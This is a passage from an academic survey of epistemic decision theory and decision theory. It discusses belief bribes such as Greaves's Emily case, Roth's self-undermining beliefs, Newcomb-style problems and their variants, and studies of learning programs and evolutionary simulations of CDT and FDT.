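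He first refines the example. Suppose Christensen believes that emperor angelfish have green stripes because he remembers a picture in a book. If the device changed only that belief, his beliefs would become incoherent, so it must also adjust related ones. He may lose some true beliefs as a result, such as his accurate memory of a misprinted picture. To make up for this, the device gives him many new true beliefs about other fish. It could also display all the changes in advance and mark which beliefs are true. If it would be rational for him to use the device without the display, it can hardly be irrational to press "continue" after reading the list.

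The children respond to Emily's belief, while the fish are the same whatever Christensen believes. Most writers on the case treat this difference as crucial, but Schwarz thinks the problem is instead that Emily's new beliefs would clash with her experience. She would be looking at a child while convinced that no child was there and that she wasn't hallucinating. Something is deeply wrong with such a person, however accurate her other beliefs are, and a theory based only on accuracy can't explain why.

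The clash disappears if the bribe also makes Emily believe that she has taken a drug that causes hallucinations of children. Schwarz is less sure about this version but still thinks she would be irrational. He considers whether this is because she has never had any evidence of taking a drug, but he thinks it would still be fine for Christensen to use the device if it gave him many true beliefs and one false belief about fish for which he has never had any evidence. The cases still differ in importance, because whether we can trust our senses matters to almost everything else we believe, unlike the diet of parrotfish.

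If that explanation is right, Emily has a reason to hold out for a larger bribe rather than refuse every offer. Ten truths about children may not make up for a false belief about her senses, but some larger set of equally important truths might. Schwarz's earlier point about the clash with experience is a better reason to refuse outright, though it applies only to bribes that produce such a clash.

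### Believing what would be true if believed

Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, defends a rule that seems to recommend taking bribes: "You should believe what it would be best to believe". He argues for it using beliefs that undermine themselves. In his example, your friend Artie Choke has committed a murder and all the evidence points to him, but you can't bring yourself to believe he did it, and you know that you don't. The proposition "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it" is then true and strongly supported by your evidence. Yet you shouldn't believe it, because if you did, it would be false. Roth concludes that we should ask how good a belief would be if we had it, rather than whether the proposition is in fact true or likely.

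He supports this with a general principle that if you ought to do something, doing it shouldn't cancel the obligation. A rule that requires you to believe whatever your evidence now supports violates this principle, because it would require you to believe the sentence about Artie and then, once you believed it, to stop.

Roth thinks he can still refuse bribes. In his example, someone is putting presents into numbered boxes, and the first box plainly contains a pile of mud. If you believe that the first box contains a good present, the good presents will go into the even-numbered boxes, so you can be right about all the rest. Roth rejects the offer by further claiming that a belief isn't made better by causing other good beliefs or preventing bad ones. The only effect that counts is its effect on its own truth. Bob may therefore believe that he will clear the chasm or that he won't, since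 either belief would be true, but Emily gains nothing by denying that the child is there, since that belief would be false.

Roth's view is close to Berker's principle but forbids less. It rules out credit for *causing* other good beliefs, and neither of Bojan's two credences causally affects the other, so Bojan has no excuse to stay incoherent. But Roth introduces the claim about value mainly because it blocks the bribes, so someone who doubts that taking them is wrong has no independent reason to accept the claim.

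Roth also objects to Konek and Levinstein. On their view, he says, you should believe the sentence about Artie even though you shouldn't choose to believe it. They can answer that the rational state is to believe that Artie did it, in which case the sentence is obviously false. His other objection is harder to meet. We can offer someone many fitting desires in return for one foolish desire, such as wanting the box of mud. Konek and Levinstein reject bribes for belief because beliefs should fit the world, but desires have the opposite direction of fit, so Roth thinks they would have to accept the bribe for desire, though he considers the two bribes equally bad.

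### Taking the bribe after all

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks Emily should deny that the child is there. According to Marxen, he thinks we resist this conclusion because we rely on a shortcut. Working out expected accuracy is hard, so we check whether a belief fits the evidence instead. The two methods agree except in bizarre cases where beliefs affect their own accuracy, so on his view we shouldn't trust our intuitions about mind-reading children.

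Marxen replies that such cases are common. Sony has to do some unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. He has a 50% chance of getting it done, and he will do badly if he doesn't. He also knows that if he became certain of doing badly, he would give up preparing and almost certainly do badly. A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25, while certainty of failure has an inaccuracy close to 0. If Sony should have the most accurate credences he can, he should be certain that he will fail. Marxen gives similar examples about bad days at work and missed basketball shots. None of these cases offers a true belief as a bribe, so Joyce and Weatherson's calculation doesn't help. Sony's pessimism would also pass Joyce's test, because it would still look accurate to him once he had it.

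Roth adds that if we judged beliefs only by their fit with the evidence, believing the sentence about Artie would seem fine to us, but it seems terrible. Neither objection proves that Emily should refuse, but Sony's case makes it much harder to dismiss our reaction to Emily's case as an effect of its strange story.

### Which replies also cover Embezzlement?

Under the causal theory, Charlie should already believe her colleague is guilty, whatever he has done to her files, so only a follower of the evidential theory needs another reason to refuse the bribe.

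Joyce and Weatherson's calculation gives her a reason not to deny his guilt completely. With ten statements in the files, there are again 2,048 states, and her total expected inaccuracy is again 0.999 if she accepts his guilt and 2 if she denies it. But partial denial lowers her expected inaccuracy more than it lowers Emily's, because the files are either all accurate or all scrambled. Against a perfect predictor, a credence of 0.5 in his guilt brings it down to about 0.87. Under the evidential theory, she should still be undecided about something she has conclusive evidence for.

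Konek and Levinstein extend their account to every kind of link between facts and beliefs, so it covers Charlie. If she denies her colleague's guilt, her evidence supports another set of beliefs over her own. Carr's measure also covers her, because it ignores both evidential and causal links, but it allows her to keep her initial opinion about the files. Wedgwood's theory more specifically requires her to believe that he is guilty and assign each statement a credence of about 0.5. Under Berker's principle, the files are irrelevant to what she should believe about her colleague. Roth's rule gives the same verdict, because the belief that he is innocent would be false if she held it, and its connection with the files can't improve it.

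Schwarz's reply helps least, because Charlie needn't be looking at anything that contradicts her denial, and her other beliefs depend far less on one colleague's honesty than on whether she can trust her eyes. If the bribe also adjusted her memory of the evidence, as the downloader adjusts Christensen's other beliefs about fish, her denial would look much like the false belief about fish that Schwarz is willing to accept.

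## Testing decision theories over many problems

Greaves designed Emily's garden as a difficult case for accuracy-based theories, and a theory that fails there may do well almost everywhere else. For the same reason, decision theories need to be tested on many problems. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces FDT to the idea that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. But a pattern that benefits the agent in one problem can harm the agent in another. No single problem can rank decision theories, because for any theory we can describe one predictor who rewards its followers and another who rewards followers of its rivals.

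### Two pairs of predictors

Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology are one such pair. Everybody takes both boxes in these games. In the Revenge, the million goes to people who would two-box in the *ordinary* Newcomb problem, and in the Apology it goes to people who would one-box there.

To find out what a player would do there, the predictor simulates her and tells the simulation that this is Newcomb's problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* sets out the options of a follower of FDT in the Revenge:

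| Her answer when told it is Newcomb's problem | Her answer when told it is the Revenge | What she gets in the Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

If the simulated player knows about the trick, she ends up in the last row. If the simulated player believes the predictor, she ends up in the second row. A follower of CDT gets $1,001,000 without knowing anything about simulations, because she would take both boxes anyway.

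In another pair of predictors, one gives $1,000,000 to followers of CDT and the other gives it to followers of FDT, regardless of how they behave. The table shows what each player gets if the predictors are perfect and the simulated players believe what they hear. The last two columns show two possible sets of weights, which determine how much each problem counts towards a theory's average.

| Problem | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT | Equal weights | Uneven weights |
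|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Predictor pays followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Predictor pays followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | 20% | 20% |

With equal weights, FDT averages $600,400 and CDT averages $400,600. The uneven weights differ only by moving a tenth of the total weight from the Apology to the Revenge, but with them CDT averages $500,600 and FDT averages $500,400.

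In general, write N, R and A for the weights on Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology, and C and F for the weights on the predictors who pay followers of CDT and of FDT. FDT's lead is

$999,000 × N + $1,000,000 × (A − R + F − C)

If the two problems in each pair have the same weight, the bracket is zero and only Newcomb's problem matters. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* relies on this symmetry to conclude that FDT wins overall. But two problems can be equally easy to describe without being equally common. Someone who faced only Newcomb's problem and the Revenge, equally often, would average $500 more by following CDT.

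In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz uses the Revenge against the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's proposal that we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor. Schwarz points out that people who did this would lose a million dollars if they met the Revenge instead. He finds the Revenge no more far-fetched or unfair than the original problem, and asks how anyone could know which they are more likely to face.

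One of his readers answered that we play something like Newcomb's game whenever somebody judges our character before deciding whether to trust us, while vengeful demons are rare. The reader seems right about the demons, since a driver or an employer wants people who will be reliable in the dealing at hand and has no motive to reward those who would be unreliable in some other one. But another reader replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other. Those concerns may give a follower of CDT an ordinary reason to cooperate in many everyday cases. If so, N is small too, and so is FDT's lead.

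### What the agent is told

A tester must choose the problems, how to weight them and what to tell the agents. This information can change the agents' answers as well as their scores.

A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes a small Newcomb problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of the Revenge with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. The big prize in the Revenge goes to people who would two-box in the small game. A follower of FDT who knows only about the small game takes one box. If she knows about both games and cares equally about the money in each, two-boxing costs her $999 if the small game is real and gains her $1 billion if she is in a simulation run for the Revenge. She should two-box if she thinks the chance that she is in the simulation is more than about one in a million. So FDT's recommendation in the small game depends on which other games the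 tester includes and how likely the tester makes them.

A tester can also lie to agents, for example by telling them that button A pays $10 and button B pays nothing when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all press A and get nothing. The same comment introduces a "Bad Decision Theory", which always recommends the opposite of CDT, so its followers press B and get the $10. Nobody would count this in the theory's favour, and Demski's requirement that problems be calibrated would exclude the game.

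Telling players that they might be in a simulation can make decision theories agree. CDT's $1,000 in Newcomb's problem assumes that the player is sure she is real. As Neal argued, a player who thinks she may be the simulation, and who cares what happens to the real player, takes one box under CDT. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* requires that players in a proper test be told what simulations they might be in. One reader objected that CDT and FDT would then hardly ever disagree, so the test would have very little to measure.

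### Should only fair problems count?

Defenders of FDT usually want to count only fair problems, where payoffs depend on what agents choose or would choose in the problem at hand. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends this restriction by comparison with "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when we average over every possible problem. People who learn of such a theorem keep looking for good methods and assume that some problems are more likely than others. Similarly, we can imagine a world where torture victims secretly enjoy it and still think that torture is wrong.

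There is a better argument for leaving out the Revenge and the Apology. Newcomb's problem has no mirror image of the same kind. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box for players it expects to take both boxes *in this very game*. Followers of both theories take both and get $1,001,000. To make followers of FDT lose the million, the predictor has to respond to something other than the choice they are facing. (The machine with two buttons, which pays people for defying a named theory, shows that this doesn't hold for every game in which only the choice affects the payoff.)

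The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way as the Revenge, because both tie the contents of a box to somebody's verdict in a decision problem. He adds, much as MacAskill did, that each theory does best by its own measure of success, so defenders of FDT can't answer the objection by counting only the gains that depend on the agent's decision algorithm.

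The comparison with the Revenge is the weaker part of this objection, because a player in the Revenge can't get the million by choosing differently, however predictable she is. The second part is harder to answer. Letting payoffs depend on what agents *would* choose already holds them responsible for forecasts of their choices, as FDT does. A causal decision theorist could instead list problems in which nobody forecasts anything and payoffs depend only on what a choice causes. CDT and FDT would tie on nearly all of them. FDT does better only when we add problems like Newcomb's, and the two sides disagree about whether to add them.

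One could drop the idea of fairness and weight problems by how often we expect agents to meet them. An agent's decision theory could then be to identify the kind of problem it faces and apply whichever rule does best there. But this wouldn't help in the Revenge, because the simulated player sees exactly what a player in the ordinary problem sees.

### The agent who can simulate her predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem normally has more computing power than the player, but in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the player has more. She can run the predictor's whole program before she chooses and learn what it predicted. The predictor can't run her program, but it can reason about her in general terms.

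A player whose computer is fast enough to find out the forecast knows what is in the opaque box, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that she will do this whatever the forecast is, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. A player with a slower computer can't find out the forecast, so she still has to consider how it depends on her reasoning. She therefore takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

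*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a formal version in which the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. The agent can prove that it would get nothing by one-boxing, but it can't prove that it would get $1,000,000. Perhaps the agent is right to take both boxes, since its axioms don't imply that the predictor's are consistent. The result is still worrying, because all the agent's proofs favour the choice that earns the smaller prize.

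FDT should handle this, since its followers leave the thousand even when they can see the million. Whether it does depends on how we treat a calculation the agent has already finished. If she supposes her own procedure had a different output, she must decide whether the predictor's program would have too. Yudkowsky and Soares take the map of such dependencies as given, but it is unclear how to draw it in this case.

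A clever agent can lose at bargaining in the same way. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human playing against an excellent predictor writes 9, expecting the predictor to foresee this and write 1. The predictor does so, and its skill at prediction leaves it with $1 while the human gets $9.

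Extra computing power can be an advantage as well as a handicap. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a player with enough computing power to tell whether she is inside the predictor's simulation. She takes one box if she is and both if she isn't, which earns her $1,001,000.

People disagree about whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* accepts that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor cares only about the agent's decision. But in Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can forecast an agent reliably only if her algorithm is simple enough, so the algorithm seems to matter too. Someone who thinks the problem is fair can reply by imagining a long series of games in which the predictor learns from earlier ones. It will eventually learn what she does, whatever program she runs, so only her policy will then affect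 her winnings.

The substitution test suggests that they have different versions in mind. Suppose the fast player ignores what she has computed and takes one box. If the predictor would have foreseen this, she gets the million, as the slow player does, and the problem is fair, though choosing well is hard for a fast player. The problem is unfair if her program is too complicated for the predictor to forecast, because she may then find the box empty when a simpler one-boxer would have found it full.

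### Programs that learn by trial and error

Everitt and colleagues programmed agents to follow CDT or EDT. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that start without a decision theory and learn which actions are rewarded.

One of their examples is a self-driving car that drives cautiously on some days, chosen at random, and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same either way, and caution looks best. But once everyone knows that these cars are always cautious, people cut in front of them. The car's results then depend on both its policy (the probability with which it takes each action) and how it drives that day.

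In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the program will take one box, and it fills the opaque box with probability *p*. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The average rewards are:

One box: 10*p*

Both boxes: 10*p* + 5

The program's own mixture of the two: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing for any given policy, but the best policy is to one-box every time. That earns 10 a round, while two-boxing every time earns 5.

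The programs keep an estimate of each action's reward. They increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate, but still try the others occasionally. Bell and colleagues proved that if the estimates become accurate, such a program can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are all the best available given that the program has that policy. In this game, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. If a program nearly always takes one box, it will learn from its experiments that taking both usually earns 15. It then takes both more often, so the predictor fills the box less often, and the program can't settle until it always takes both and earns 5. A program that stops experimenting early enough can settle on taking one box, because it never learns that taking both would usually earn 15.

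Some programs never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already picked a city using the traveller's own probabilities of choosing each one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common kind of program can't settle on an even split because it gives nearly all the probability to whichever action currently looks better.

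A different kind, called softmax, favours the better-looking action only slightly at first and more strongly over time. Bell and colleagues ran it on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. It reliably learned the best policy, choosing Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as this preference for the better-looking action strengthened slowly enough. They ran at least 20,000 trials at each speed. But they also proved that softmax programs almost never settle on a three-action problem they constructed. Both kinds also kept changing their policies in a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss costs ten times what a win earns and the opponent uses the program's own probabilities. Bell and colleagues suspect that the programs would never settle in this game but have no proof.

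The two-boxing result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecast each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, including the experimental ones, the program would learn to one-box because one-boxing would pay more. Demski's accidental slips matter for the same reason. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learners that estimate the value of whole policies usually end up with the policy that pays best. Their own study covers only simple programs that estimate the value of separate actions, so it gives two-boxers little support. They regard such results as failures that better programs should correct.

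### Theories that compete for offspring

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped that a simulation could settle arguments about FDT that philosophical debate hadn't. His agents play a game 100 times per generation. Then 1% of them reproduce and 1% die, with odds that depend on their earnings, and another 0.1% switch to a random type.

His first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each, and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the 10,000 agents always defect, as CDT recommends, another third always cooperate, and the rest follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent gets a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents average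 6.8, agents who always defect average 6.1, and agents who always cooperate average 3.1.

FDT took over the population, even when its followers began as a small minority. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT's followers always defected and did no better than CDT's. They began to win at about 65%.

This game isn't fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Suppose we replace a follower of FDT with someone who responds to every signal exactly as she does but belongs to a different type. Followers of FDT would usually recognise the newcomer as an outsider and defect, so the newcomer would get a lower payoff for the same behaviour. The unconditional cooperators do badly partly for this reason. FDT therefore succeeds here partly because its followers cooperate only with each other.

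The second game uses two transparent boxes, and each agent's payoff depends on a forecast of what it would do on seeing both full. With a large prize H, a small prize L and a predictor of accuracy *a*, the averages are:

Leave the small prize: *a*H + (1 − *a*)L

Take everything: (1 − *a*)H + L

Leaving the small prize pays more when H/L is greater than *a*/(2*a* − 1). For a 99% accurate predictor, the large prize only has to be about 1% bigger than the small one. Topper used prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 with this accuracy, and FDT spread so fast that the results after 200 generations were the same even when the population started with only CDT followers. When he picked the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time.

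In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get close to two thirds of the average guess. A third of the agents guess at random. Followers of FDT assume that others of their kind will make the same guess as they do, and so choose 21.05, which is the target. Followers of CDT guess 23.68, because Topper has them ignore other followers of CDT when they estimate the average. FDT's share of the population eventually levelled off at about 78%.

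Topper admits that his model of CDT is rather shallow here. A follower of CDT can't cause others like her to guess 21, but CDT allows her to predict that they will. The result therefore reflects the rule he gave these agents more than it reflects CDT.

The transparent boxes are a cleaner test, but Rachel could have predicted the outcome, because she already agrees that people who leave the thousand get richer. If they also have more children, there will be more of them. Topper also chose which games to run, and none of them resembles the Revenge. If his agents had faced the Revenge often enough, followers of CDT would have had more offspring.

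### Can Newcomb problems test a theory at all?

In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (*Philosophies*, 2024), Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that Newcomb problems can't show which theory of rational choice is correct. One-boxers and two-boxers each have good reasons by their own standards, but those reasons count for nothing by the other side's standards. The two sides can only embarrass each other, with the one-boxer asking why the two-boxer isn't rich and the two-boxer asking why the one-boxer isn't $1,000 richer. Each can answer that the missing money was reserved for irrational people.

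Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare this to a woman who isn't superstitious and walks under a ladder in front of a superstitious friend. The woman immediately trips, her keys fall down a drain and a car squashes her hat. She looks ridiculous, but she made no mistake. They think Newcomb's problem makes everyone look ridiculous, because both sides miss out on some money by doing what they consider rational. On their view, this makes a choice absurd, which is a different kind of drawback from being irrational.

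Schwarz and Bales also found a deadlock over Newcomb's problem, but Bourne and Caddick Bourne extend the idea to an example by Huw Price. God offers someone a bet on a fair coin that pays £100 for correctly calling heads or £50 for correctly calling tails. Satan, who can see the future, truthfully adds that the coin lands tails on about 99% of the occasions when this person bets. By Satan's figures, a bet on heads is worth about £1 on average and a bet on tails about £49.50. Price thinks one should obviously bet on tails. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think a causal decision theorist can reasonably go by the coin's objective chances, bet on heads and say once again that the winnings were reserved for the irrational.

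This defence is weak because anyone can use it. Dudley, who pays $3,000 every month for a box that he could get for free, could say that Watson's profits are reserved for the irrational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne could answer that no serious theory recommends what Dudley does. They say that each side in Newcomb's problem can make some case that its conception of rationality is viable in other situations. But then we need other problems to find out which conceptions are viable.

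The best answer to them is a problem in which a theory's followers lose by their own standard. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites one that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the customer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

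Since the seller can't have expected the customer to buy both boxes, at least one of them contains $3. A follower of CDT must therefore think that one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That makes it worth at least $1.50 to her, so she buys it for $1. But whichever box she buys contains $3 only 25% of the time, so she gets back 75 cents on average, an average loss of 25 cents.

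Unlike a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, this customer can't say that she did as well as possible with the boxes in front of her. With the same boxes, she would have been 25 cents better off on average if she had walked away. Bales could at least defend Hare and Hedden's agent for choosing the empty crate by pointing out that the causal comparison was a tie, but here the customer loses by that comparison.

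She might reply that she was right to buy but picked the wrong box, since the other was probably full. But she knew before she paid that whichever box she picked would probably be empty. Bourne and Caddick Bourne may still be right about Newcomb's own problem, where no such comparison counts against the two-boxer. Causal decision theorists need a better explanation of why they would keep buying from this seller.
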